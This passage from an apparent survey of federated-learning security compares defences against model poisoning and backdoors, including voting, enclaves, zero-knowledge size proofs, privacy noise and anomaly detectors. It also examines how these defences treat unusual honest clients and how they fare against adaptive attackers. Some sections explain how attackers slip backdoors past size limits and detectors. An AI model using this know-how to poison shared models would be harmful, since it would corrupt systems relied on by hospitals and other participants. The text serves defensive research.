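The server can certify the combined model under secure aggregation, since this requires only the sum of the clients' updates, but it must have suitable test data. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the clients' data instead. After each round, the server sends the new global model and about 20 earlier ones to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client tests them on its own data and votes on whether the new model is poisoned.

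A client bases its vote on two error rates per class: how often the model misses examples of the class, and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. With ten classes, this gives 20 rates. The client calculates how much each rate has changed since the last accepted model and compares the pattern of changes with those from earlier rounds. If the new pattern is more isolated than recent ones were, the client votes "poisoned". The server discards the round if at least $q$ clients vote this way ($q=5$ by default).

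On CIFAR-10, the voters caught every poisoned model at the default settings and wrongly rejected 2–3% of honest ones. A server using only its own data also caught every attack but rejected 11–19% of honest models. None of the voters had examples of the backdoor, so they were detecting its side effects on ordinary images. However, each run included only a few poisoned models, and the results depended heavily on the settings. On handwritten digits, the method missed every attack when it compared the new model with 10 earlier ones but caught them all with 20.

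Voters may also lie. Malicious clients can approve a poisoned model or vote against an honest one to stop training. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ voters are liars and a share $\rho$ of the honest voters fail to notice a poisoned model. The quorum then has to satisfy

$$m < q \le (1-\rho)(n-m),$$

so that the liars can't block an honest model by themselves and the remaining honest voters can still block a poisoned one. Andreina and colleagues estimated that up to half of the honest voters could be wrong. With ten voters, this allows at most three liars, and only if the server lowers $q$ to 4. The condition also ignores honest voters who reject a good model by mistake, whose votes would help the liars block it.

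Random selection can break this limit, as it can for the clients drawn for training. If 20% of a large population is malicious, at least four of the ten voters are malicious in about 12% of rounds.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who adjusted the backdoored model until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. The combined vote of clients and server still caught all of these models, apparently because the attacker couldn't predict how they would behave on other people's data. But Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) found in *CrowdGuard* that a backdoor worked 80% of the time when they tested BaFFLe. They were testing a competitor to their own method, on a less fully trained model. BaFFLe works best once training has stabilized, because large changes between honest rounds can hide an attack.

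When BaFFLe detects a backdoor, it rejects the whole round, including honest clients' updates, because it can't identify the attacker. An attacker can exploit this by submitting obvious backdoors. If 10% of clients are malicious and ten train in each round, about 65% of rounds include at least one attacker, and the server might have to discard all of those rounds.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs after training

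Another option is to accept that the model may have a backdoor and try to stop anyone from exploiting it. Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, designed a filter to do this in systems with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them.

The filter monitors "dormant" neurons, which stay almost inactive on clean inputs but respond strongly to a backdoor trigger. Setting it up requires running the finished model on a small clean dataset to measure normal activity and set a threshold for each class. When a new input pushes these neurons above the threshold, the system returns no prediction. On a model with 90% accuracy on clean images and a backdoor that worked 99% of the time, the filter caught all the poisoned images.

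That result is hard to judge without knowing how many clean images the filter rejects, since a filter that rejected everything would also score 100%. The clean dataset is also a problem, because federated learning is most useful where nobody can collect representative data in one place. If the dataset lacks some unusual but legitimate inputs, the filter may mistake them for triggers.

The filter doesn't identify a malicious client or even a corrupted round. It also leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who runs a copy without the filter is unprotected.

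### Inspection inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the computer's owner can't normally read. Another machine can check which program an enclave is running before sending it any data. A program in an enclave can therefore inspect individual models without showing them to the server's operator.

CrowdGuard, the system that Rieger and colleagues proposed, uses enclaves on both the server and the clients:

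1. Each client encrypts its trained model and sends it to the server's enclave, which passes all the models on to the clients' enclaves.
2. Each client's enclave runs every model on that client's data. It measures how far the output of each layer has moved from the global model's output.
3. It runs statistical tests to check whether the models look like a single group. If they don't, it splits them into two clusters, marks the smaller cluster as poisoned, and repeats the tests on the rest.
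4. Each client's enclave sends the server's enclave a list of votes, one for each model. The server's enclave sorts the lists into two clusters, drops the smaller cluster, and follows the most common list in the larger one.
5. The server's enclave averages the models that remain.

Looking at the inner layers helps because a backdoor has to change something inside the network, even if the attacker trains the model to give normal answers on clean images. To bring out small differences, each client divides a model's distance from the global model by that of its own model, which it knows to be honest. If this ratio is $r$, the score is $(r-1)^2$, with a minus sign when $r$ is below 1. The score is 0.01 for a model that has moved 10% further than the client's own, and 0.25 for one that has moved 50% further.

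In the main tests on CIFAR-10, nine of 20 clients were malicious and tried to keep their models close to the global one. CrowdGuard detected every poisoned model and rejected no honest ones. It did the same when Rieger and colleagues varied the type of backdoor, how much the clients' data differed, and the share of malicious clients (up to 49%). The only exception was the first round of training from random weights, when it accepted every model, but the backdoor had no effect at that stage. In one comparison, the median also stopped the backdoor, but its model was only 10% accurate, no better than guessing, while CrowdGuard's was 62% accurate.

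These are the strongest results of any method that works without showing the server individual updates. But the tests used only two small image datasets. CrowdGuard also almost never failed in these tests, so they don't show how much harder an attacker would have to try to beat it.

The enclaves keep the models secret, but a malicious client can still give its own enclave false data and so produce false votes, which is why the method needs an honest majority. Privacy is also at risk, because researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as patterns in memory use, and Rieger and colleagues didn't try to defend against this. CrowdGuard sends every client's model to every other client's computer, so a broken enclave would expose far more than one client's data.

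Unlike BaFFLe, CrowdGuard identifies which models are poisoned, so the server can exclude the clients that sent them and keep the rest. It took an average of 29.5 seconds to check 20 models inside an enclave. The method is practical for a group of hospitals with suitable hardware, but much less practical for phones, because manufacturers often restrict access to enclaves.

### Proving that an update is small

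A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update has a certain property without revealing the update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses these proofs to enforce a limit on the size of each update, which prevents one client from overwhelming the average.

The client first sends a commitment to each weight $w$ in its update, which fixes the value without revealing it:

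$$c = g^{w} h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a secret random number. Multiplying two commitments gives $g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$, a commitment to the sum, so the server can combine updates without opening any of them. The client then proves that the committed values are within the limit.

The proof has to account for numbers that wrap around. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 101 and the squares of an update's weights must add up to at most 10. The square of a single weight of 45 is 2,025, which wraps around to 5 and appears to pass. RoFL therefore also requires a proof that each weight is small enough to prevent this.

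*Armadillo* (2025) describes a different proof, based on the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. To show that an update $x$ is no longer than $B$, the client finds four whole numbers that satisfy

$$x_1^2 + \cdots + x_\ell^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 = B^2.$$

For the update (1, 2) and a limit of 5, the remainder is 25 − 5 = 20, which is $4^2 + 2^2 + 0^2 + 0^2$. An update longer than 5 would leave a negative remainder, and squares can't add up to a negative number. This proof needs a similar safeguard against wrapping around.

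Such proofs take a lot of time and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 weights, RoFL's proof of total length took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a slow one. The client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. Limiting each weight separately can take less work, because the server can check a random sample after the clients have committed to their values. If 0.5% of the weights break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has a 1 in 100 million chance of missing all of them. Sampling cut the time to create this kind of proof from 154 seconds to 9, but it could still miss an attack that changes only a few weights.

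*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to almost any test of a single update, such as whether it points in roughly the same direction as the last global change. Each client splits its update and proof into pieces and sends one to each of the other clients. The pieces reveal nothing unless enough clients combine them. The other clients check their pieces, and the server combines the results using an error-correcting code that tolerates false reports. The server can remove bad updates as long as fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for a small digit classifier and 20.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 model. The CIFAR-10 model lost about 7% in accuracy because EIFFeL had to compress its updates heavily.

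Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that RoFL has to abandon a round when a proof fails, because the other clients' masks do not cancel without the bad update. Lycklama and colleagues write that the server discards the bad update and flags the client. In either case, the server can trace the failed proof to a particular client and exclude that client from later rounds. EIFFeL also identifies clients whose updates fail the test, but not malicious clients whose updates pass.

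More recent systems differ in who checks the updates and what they check. In *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), the clients jointly calculate the length of each hidden update, and the protocol excludes any client whose update has the wrong length. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients scale their updates to a standard length. An optional proof that they did so removes the need to trust that the server isn't colluding with a client. *SLVR* (2025) also tests each hidden update on other clients' data and compares its accuracy with the previous global model's. This should catch updates that damage the model, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged could pass.

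### How a small update can carry a backdoor

A valid proof shows only that an update is within the limit. Lycklama and colleagues found that the limit stopped attackers who had just one round to plant a backdoor, because these attackers could no longer scale up their updates. The limit didn't stop an attacker who took part in every round and chose rare inputs.

Suppose 40 clients train in each round, and one attacker always sends an update of the maximum allowed length in the same direction. The attacker shifts the average by 1/40 of that length each round. If the honest clients' updates have no effect in that direction, the model will have moved by 12.5 times the maximum length after 500 rounds, although each of the attacker's updates was within the limit.

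Honest clients can counteract backdoors aimed at common inputs. Many have correctly labelled ordinary 7s, so they quickly undo an attempt to make the model read 7s as 1s, but few have examples of the European-style 7 with a bar through it, so they do little to correct errors on those. Lycklama and colleagues limited each update to 1.5 times the median length and had one attacker participate in every round. Backdoors aimed at common inputs stayed below 10% accuracy throughout training. The one for European-style 7s reached 50% after 75 rounds, and one that labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks reached 50% after 500 rounds. Adding a pixel pattern to ordinary images also made the backdoor much more successful, because the pattern turned common inputs into rare ones.

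*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a client could prove that it carried out a training step correctly. Even this stronger proof might not help, because an attacker can often produce a poisoned update by training normally on mislabelled data.

Size limits are still worth having, especially for phones. Lycklama and colleagues say an attacker would have to control more than 1% of the devices to take part in enough rounds, which could mean hundreds of thousands of phones. In a group of hospitals that all take part in every round, the attacker would need to control only one.

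### The combined cost of privacy and robustness

Clients can add random noise to their updates instead of hiding them completely, so that the server can still notice large outliers but learns little about any one client.

Differential privacy measures how well the noise protects a client. If two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ differ only in one client's data, then for any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

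where $M$ is the training process and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means that the outcome reveals less about the client, but it requires more noise.

The amount of noise needed to protect clients' privacy depends on whom they trust. A trusted server can add noise once, to the average. If the clients don't trust the server, each has to add enough noise to protect itself, and the total is much larger. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, studied CafCor, an option in between in which each pair of clients shares a secret. As in secure aggregation, one client in the pair adds noise and the other subtracts it, so most of the noise cancels in the average. Each client may also add a little noise of its own.

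Malicious clients can leave out their half of the shared noise, so the other half remains in the average. The noise also spreads out the honest updates, which makes a malicious update harder to detect. CafCor therefore finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of clients whose updates lie far out in that direction. It repeats this several times and keeps the weighted average for which this maximum variation is smallest.

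The next table shows how the error from privacy noise depends on the number of weights $d$, clients $n$ and malicious clients $f$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The rates for a trusted server and for independent noise are the best possible without attackers, while CafCor's rate allows for attackers.

| Who adds the noise | Error | Relative error with 100 clients, 5 malicious |
|---|---|---|
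| Trusted server | $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 1 |
| Clients with shared secrets (CafCor) | $(f+1)\,d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 6 |
| Each client independently | $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ | 100 |

CafCor's advantage shrinks as the number of attackers grows and disappears if they make up a fixed share of a growing population. If the trimmed mean replaces CafCor's own filter, the proven error rises to $fd/(n\varepsilon^2)$, which is 500 in the example and worse than when each client adds noise independently. These errors are all upper limits, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another method with shared secrets could do better than CafCor.

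In experiments with 100 clients, 5 of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST, the same as training with a trusted server at the same privacy level and no attackers. Plain averaging reached roughly 30% at most when each client added its own noise. CafCor's accuracy fell by 8% on MNIST if the malicious clients revealed their secrets to the server.

CafCor reduces the influence of unusual updates without identifying any client as malicious or rejecting whole rounds. With this much noise, an honest client can easily look unusual by chance.

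The privacy guarantee in these experiments was also very weak. With 5 malicious clients, $\varepsilon$ was 27.8 on MNIST, so one client's data could make an outcome about a trillion times more likely. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 would limit this factor to 2.7 but need far more noise. The experiments show that privacy noise and robust filtering can work together, but not that they can do so with enough privacy to reassure a hospital.

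## Do the checks mistake unusual honest clients for attackers?

Honest clients can look suspicious even without privacy noise, because their updates reflect their data. Suppose ten hospitals train a model to read chest scans, and one serves a community where a rare inherited lung disease is common. The global model has learned from few such patients and misreads many of their scans. These errors produce large gradients, so this hospital's update will probably be larger than the others and point in a different direction. A server that ranks clients by how far their updates are from the rest would rank this hospital as the most suspicious, even though its update contains the information most needed to improve the model.

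Something similar happens with real hospitals. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each divided among the institutions that collected the data. In the heart disease data, a Swiss hospital had only 30 of the 486 training patients and sent the updates furthest from the others. With no attacker present, the median gave it about half the influence it would have had in an equal average. In a dataset of skin images, the outlier was the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images. The median cut its influence by about half too, because the five smaller centres determined what counted as normal.

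Honest clients may also form several groups. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that Krum can then switch between groups or mistake an attacker positioned in the middle for the consensus.

An update's size is no more reliable a sign of an attack than its direction. In q-fair federated learning, a client multiplies its update by $F^q$, where $F$ is the model's current error on its data, so that clients the model serves badly count for more. With $q=1$, a client with an error of 2 sends an update four times as large as it would with an error of 0.5. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the server can't tell this amplification from an attacker's by size alone.

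Attackers may not stand out. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had 5 of 25 clients copy one honest client's updates. When the digit images were divided unevenly among clients, accuracy fell to 64% with the median and 37% with Krum, but stayed at 93% with plain averaging. A server could notice the duplicates, as FoolsGold would, but it couldn't tell which client was the original.

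### What a flag is worth

When attackers are rare, even an accurate test can flag mostly honest clients. If 100 of 10,000 clients are attackers, a test that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of honest clients will flag 95 attackers and 495 honest clients. Only about 16% of the flagged clients are malicious. For at least half of them to be malicious, the test would have to wrongly flag less than 1% of honest clients.

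Even that rate can hide a problem, because false alarms aren't spread evenly across honest clients. Suppose 400 of the 9,900 honest clients have unusual data, and the test flags all of them plus 1% of the other 9,500. The total is still 495 and the false positive rate is still 5%, but the server would now exclude every honest client with unusual data.

Retesting clients in later rounds helps only if the false alarms are random. The table shows the share of flagged clients that are malicious if the server acts only after several flags in a row, assuming the test misses attackers at random.

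| Flags required | Random false alarms | False alarms mostly on the 400 unusual clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 78% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 18% |

The second column is probably closer to reality when clients' data differ strongly, because a hospital with unusual patients in round 1 will still have unusual patients in round 50. A server that excludes clients after a single flag will wrongly exclude more of them as the rounds go on. If random false alarms occurred in 5% of tests, 64% of honest clients would be flagged at least once in 20 tests.

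The share of honest updates that a check rejects may also change during training. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that rejects any update pointing away from the update the server computes on its own clean data. With no attackers present, it rejected 16.5% of honest updates over all of training, but about a third of them in the last ten of 30 rounds. This is probably because the changes all clients agree on shrink as the model converges, leaving mostly the differences between clients.

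### Which clients the filters remove

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) looked at which clients Krum and MultiKrum accept. The attacker trained on pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". Ten honest clients had other pictures of the same planes, correctly labelled as airplanes. Krum never selected these ten clients. MultiKrum selected them only occasionally, when several of them were in the same round.

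The filters were therefore removing the clients best able to repair the damage. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of the correctly labelled pictures.

Wang and colleagues also measured fairness as the ratio of the model's accuracy on its worst-served client to its accuracy on its best-served one. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the model did badly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor worked. Krum is an extreme case because it discards all but one update each round.

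Aljumaily and colleagues tested this more broadly by simulating ten oilfield sites that together train a detector for 14 types of network attack. They recorded how often each rule accepted honest updates when no site was malicious. "Typical" sites are the third whose mix of traffic was most like the server's clean data, and "unusual" sites are the third whose mix was least like it. The size limits are multiples of the length of the server's own update.

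| Rule | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Unusual sites accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% |
| Size limit of 1.5, with direction check | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% |
| Size limit of 2.5, with direction check | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| Size limit of 3.5, with direction check | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

MultiKrum had to reject three of the ten sites in every round because the server had set it to expect three attackers. It mostly rejected sites with rare types of attack, which the other sites most needed to learn about. Loosening the size limit almost eliminated this bias and didn't weaken the defence against clients that sent reversed updates. However, at the loosest limit in the table, a backdoor succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 40% on average against MultiKrum.

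A false accusation can harm everyone. In Malkani's tests, leaving a Hungarian hospital out of training lowered accuracy on its own patients by up to 34 percentage points. Leaving out the largest hospital, in Cleveland, lowered the model's accuracy by 19 points under the median. Accuracy fell about as much when Cleveland stayed in and attacked, so nearly all of that drop came from the absence of its honest data.

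Robust rules don't always make the model worse for honest clients, though. The next table shows Malkani's results with no attacker and all institutions counted equally. Centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the average away from a reference point. Each dataset has its own measure, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer survival, 6 regions | Skin images, 6 centres |
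|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Krum | Needs at least 5 | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

On heart disease, the median also raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital, from 66.6% to 69.8%. The models were small and mostly linear, and some hospitals had very few test patients. Even so, centred clipping barely hurt performance on any of the three datasets, while Krum seriously hurt it on both datasets where it could run. Centred clipping reduces the influence of distant updates without discarding them, so rules that limit an update's influence may treat unusual clients much better than rules that exclude suspected attackers.

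Privacy noise may add to the problem. Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* that combining strong noise with median aggregation reduced detection of rare attacks more than detection of common ones. The noise seemed to be the main cause, though the rarest attack type had only five examples.

### A floor on the error of any robust rule

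Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule can fully solve this problem. For example, suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight $x$, and each client's error is $(x-a)^2/2$, where $a$ is the best value for its data. Nine clients send messages consistent with $a=0$, and the tenth sends messages consistent with $a=10$. The best weight for the honest clients is 1 if the tenth is honest and 0 if it is lying. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to choose the same weight, which will be at least 0.5 away from the best one in at least one case. Further rounds don't help, because a lying client can keep sending the messages an honest one would.

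For the general result, let $f_j$ be the error on honest client $j$'s data and $f$ the average over all honest clients. Heterogeneity is measured by a number $\zeta^2$ such that, for every possible model $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_j\,\lVert \nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \le \zeta^2,$$

where the average runs over the honest clients. If a share $\delta$ of clients may be malicious, then for every training method there is a set of clients for which the final model $\hat x$ satisfies

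$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(\hat x)\rVert^2 \ge c\,\delta\,\zeta^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The left side would be zero at the best model. The floor doubles if the share of attackers doubles, and it quadruples if the typical distance between honest gradients doubles. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds. In the example $\delta = 0.1$ and $\zeta^2 = 9$, so $\delta\zeta^2 = 0.9$. The server's best compromise, $x=0.5$, gives a squared gradient of 0.25 in both cases.

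This is a worst-case result, and Karimireddy and colleagues also found a way to avoid it. A large enough network may be able to fit every honest client's data at once. Honest gradients then all shrink towards zero during training, so an attacker who keeps sending large ones becomes easier to detect. A large model could learn to recognise the rare lung disease without getting worse at anything else, but it can't fit the data of two users who label the same sentence with opposite sentiments.

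Later work revised the theory without removing the obstacle. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) objected that the condition on $\zeta$ excludes even basic tasks such as least-squares regression, which makes the earlier floors nearly meaningless in practice. The paper replaced it with a more realistic condition, proved a new floor, and gave a method that reaches it. Under the new condition, the share of attackers that a rule can tolerate is less than one half.

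Existing rules can do much worse than the floor requires. Karimireddy and colleagues ran another test with no attackers, and therefore no floor, in which some digits were much rarer than others. Training with the median gave only 80.4% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for plain averaging. The median-trained model had learned only the two or three most common digits. Their remedy, bucketing, averages clients' updates in small random groups before applying the rule. With groups of two, the median's accuracy rose to 95.6%.

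With bucketing, one attacker can spoil a whole group. Five attackers among 25 clients are 20% of the clients but can corrupt 5 of the 13 groups, or 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping can't guarantee more similar inputs in every round. Bucketing also makes attackers harder to identify, since a suspicious group average doesn't show which member caused it.

### How defences cope as data become less alike

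*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences under the same conditions, with both similar and heterogeneous client data. The table shows the global model's accuracy, averaged over eight kinds of model poisoning. Clients sent a gradient after every training step in the digit tests, but in the CIFAR-10 tests they trained for several steps before sending an update, as in federated averaging.

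| Defence | Digits, similar data | Digits, heterogeneous | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

Heterogeneity among clients severely weakened most defences in the digit tests. The harder task alone doesn't explain this, because accuracy without an attack fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. FLTrust held up best, but it had clean data with the same distribution as the clients' data, which a real server may not be able to get. The losses were much smaller in the CIFAR-10 tests, so the effect of heterogeneity depends heavily on how clients train. The benchmark measured accuracy and attack success, not how many honest clients each defence rejected.

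*TinyGuard* (2026) reports one contrary result. In a test where a fifth of the clients reversed their updates, a crude attack, 81% of the clients its detector flagged were malicious when data were extremely heterogeneous, compared with 80% when they were moderately so. If the detector caught every attacker, the 81% figure implies that it also flagged about 6% of honest clients. At those same rates, if only 1% of clients were malicious, about 15% of flagged clients would be malicious.

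### GShield: learning what is normal before an attack

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, designed a detector specifically for heterogeneous data. It measures how much honest clients normally vary during some early "safe rounds", which it assumes are free of attackers:

1. In each safe round, the server compares the gradients of the clients' last layers by cosine similarity and sorts the clients into two clusters.
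2. It uses only the larger, denser cluster to update the model, and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores in that cluster.
3. After the last safe round, it averages these figures to get a normal profile with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. From then on, it accepts client $i$ only if $|s_i - \mu|/\sigma$ is below a set threshold, where $s_i$ is the client's similarity score.

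If $\mu = 0.6$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the threshold is 2, the server accepts scores from 0.4 to 0.8.

The tests had 50 clients, and half of them took part in each round. Attackers relabelled one class of examples as another. The table shows the share of examples from the targeted class that the final model still classified correctly after five safe rounds. The best rival is whichever of Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME scored highest.

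| Malicious clients | Network traffic, best rival | Network traffic, GShield | Fashion-MNIST, best rival | Fashion-MNIST, GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.2% | 79.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| 15% | 53.2% | 88.9% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 83.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 76.8% | 88.8% | 92.3% |

GShield's advantage on the network data is very large when at least 15% of clients are malicious. The paper's abstract highlights an improvement of 43 to 65 percentage points, which comes from the test with 5% malicious clients. That result is less convincing because all four rivals did far better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, which is hard to explain as an effect of the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, GShield was usually less than one point ahead.

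These results show that GShield can protect a targeted class, but they don't show whether it wrongly excludes unusual honest clients. Sameera K. M. and colleagues report no false positive rate and tested only one degree of heterogeneity. GShield also always sorts clients into two clusters and treats those in one cluster as outliers or sources of low-quality updates, even when every client is honest. The hospital with the rare lung disease would probably fall into that cluster from the first round, and the server would later compare it with a profile built without its data.

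RECESS avoids this mistake by comparing a client with its own earlier behaviour, but the comparison works only if clients return and attackers' updates are inconsistent. A group of hospitals can also ask a flagged hospital about its patients before excluding it, but a server that trains on anonymous phones can't.

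## Do the checks hold against an attacker who knows them?

An attacker can try to look normal, while an honest hospital with unusual patients makes no such effort. The attacker can also prepare in advance, because researchers publish the formulas behind their defences, the usual cut-offs and often the code. An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence and designs the tampering to pass it. The AGSD, RECESS and Coward papers each test their own method against such an attacker, with mixed results.

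### Why old attacks make weak tests

The clearest rules for these tests come from research on adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, by someone who knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the agreed limits on what an attacker can do. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack. The paper compares the final attack to test data set aside when training a model, which give a fair score only if nobody has used them to improve the model.

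Existing attacks are a poor substitute for adaptive ones because their designers tuned them against existing defences. If one fails against a new defence, the defence may be strong, or the attack may not fit it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

Averaging results over attacks can also mislead. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. The model is 50% accurate under each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image will always succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Similarly, in the AlignIns tests on CIFAR-100, MultiKrum looked fairly effective on average but failed almost completely against Neurotoxin in one setting. An attacker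 who knew that a federated server used MultiKrum would choose Neurotoxin.

Even an adaptive test proves little if the attack is weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. The designers had tried to test their defences adaptively, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. They concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test, because no single strategy would have worked against every defence. A defence that survives an adaptive attack may still have a weakness that the attack's designer didn't find.

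Many federated learning researchers haven't tested their defences against adaptive attacks. In Khan and colleagues' survey of 50 papers on defences, about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels.

### An adaptive test of FLDetector

Khan and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for how FLDetector predicts each client's next update. They ran it on four datasets, with between 5% and 20% of clients malicious, using both federated averaging and a slower method in which each client sends a single gradient per round. Of the 32 combinations they tested, FLDetector missed at least some of the malicious clients in 30 and all of them in 20.

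The table shows the results with 20% of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Single gradients: malicious missed | Single gradients: honest removed | Federated averaging: malicious missed | Federated averaging: honest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first MNIST test, which had 80 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, FLDetector removed 36 honest clients and no malicious ones. That raised the attackers' share of clients from 20% to 31%.

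The FEMNIST results are weak evidence about adaptive attacks, because FLDetector also missed every malicious client there when Khan and colleagues used an existing attack and slightly altered the images or labels. They think this is because each client has a different person's handwriting, so honest updates are far apart and a malicious one can fall among them. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, FLDetector made no mistakes against the existing attack, so its failures against adaptive attacks on those datasets are much better evidence that knowing the defence helps an attacker.

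Khan and colleagues generally assumed that the attacker could see the honest clients' updates, which would be difficult in practice. For this test, they reported how many clients FLDetector misjudged but not how much the attack damaged the global model. Having to stay close to the server's prediction may limit the harm an attacker can do, so FLDetector could have reduced the damage without identifying any attackers.

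If the server uses detection results to repair the model, errors in them can also weaken the repair. FedRecover uses stored updates from the original training to estimate what the global model would have been without the malicious clients. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 66%, and FedRecover raised it to 74%. When Khan and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 30% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 30% of honest ones, FedRecover reached only 67%, one point above the attacked model.

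### A detector that depends on ten secret images

Some detectors withstand an attacker who knows the method but not the server's data. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SURA, which needs only ten clean, labelled images. The server trains each client's model for twelve steps to do worse on these images, then measures how much its error has risen. The error tends to rise more in backdoored models, so the server rejects any client whose increase is far above the median.

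On CIFAR-100 with 4 of 20 clients malicious, six existing attacks had an average success rate of 0.53%. SURA caught 95.2% of the malicious clients and rejected only 1.65% of the honest ones. Adaptive attackers who didn't have the ten images had success rates of at most 0.37%. When Kim and colleagues gave the attackers the exact images, the success rate was 0.73% with one restriction on how they could alter their updates and 94.91% without it.

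Relying on a secret can work, as it does in encryption, where everyone knows the method but not the key. But SURA uses the same ten images throughout training, so a single leak would disable it from then on. A server with more clean images could switch to new ones regularly. The choice of images didn't seem to matter much, since four different sets gave average success rates between 0.44% and 0.97%. Kim and colleagues used each set for an entire training run, though, so they didn't test switching.

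The full certification defence did better, at least against the attack Zizzo and colleagues tried, in which the attacker knew the defence's images. SURA can also fail against attacks that aren't adapted to it. When Kim and colleagues moved it to CIFAR-10 and a different type of network without adjusting its settings, the six existing attacks succeeded 26.1% of the time on average.

### Two thresholds with a gap between them

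A full-information attacker is stronger still, because it knows every honest update in the current round, the server's aggregation rule and all the rule's settings, such as the exact limit on the size of an update. It can therefore run the server's calculation in advance and see whether the tampering would get through, although it does not know the server's clean data.

Few real attackers would know this much. Phones don't normally receive each other's updates, and the clients chosen for a round may have no way to identify each other. The assumption is useful because a defence that stops this attacker should also stop one who uses the same methods with less information. But a defence that fails the test might still be good enough against a realistic attacker.

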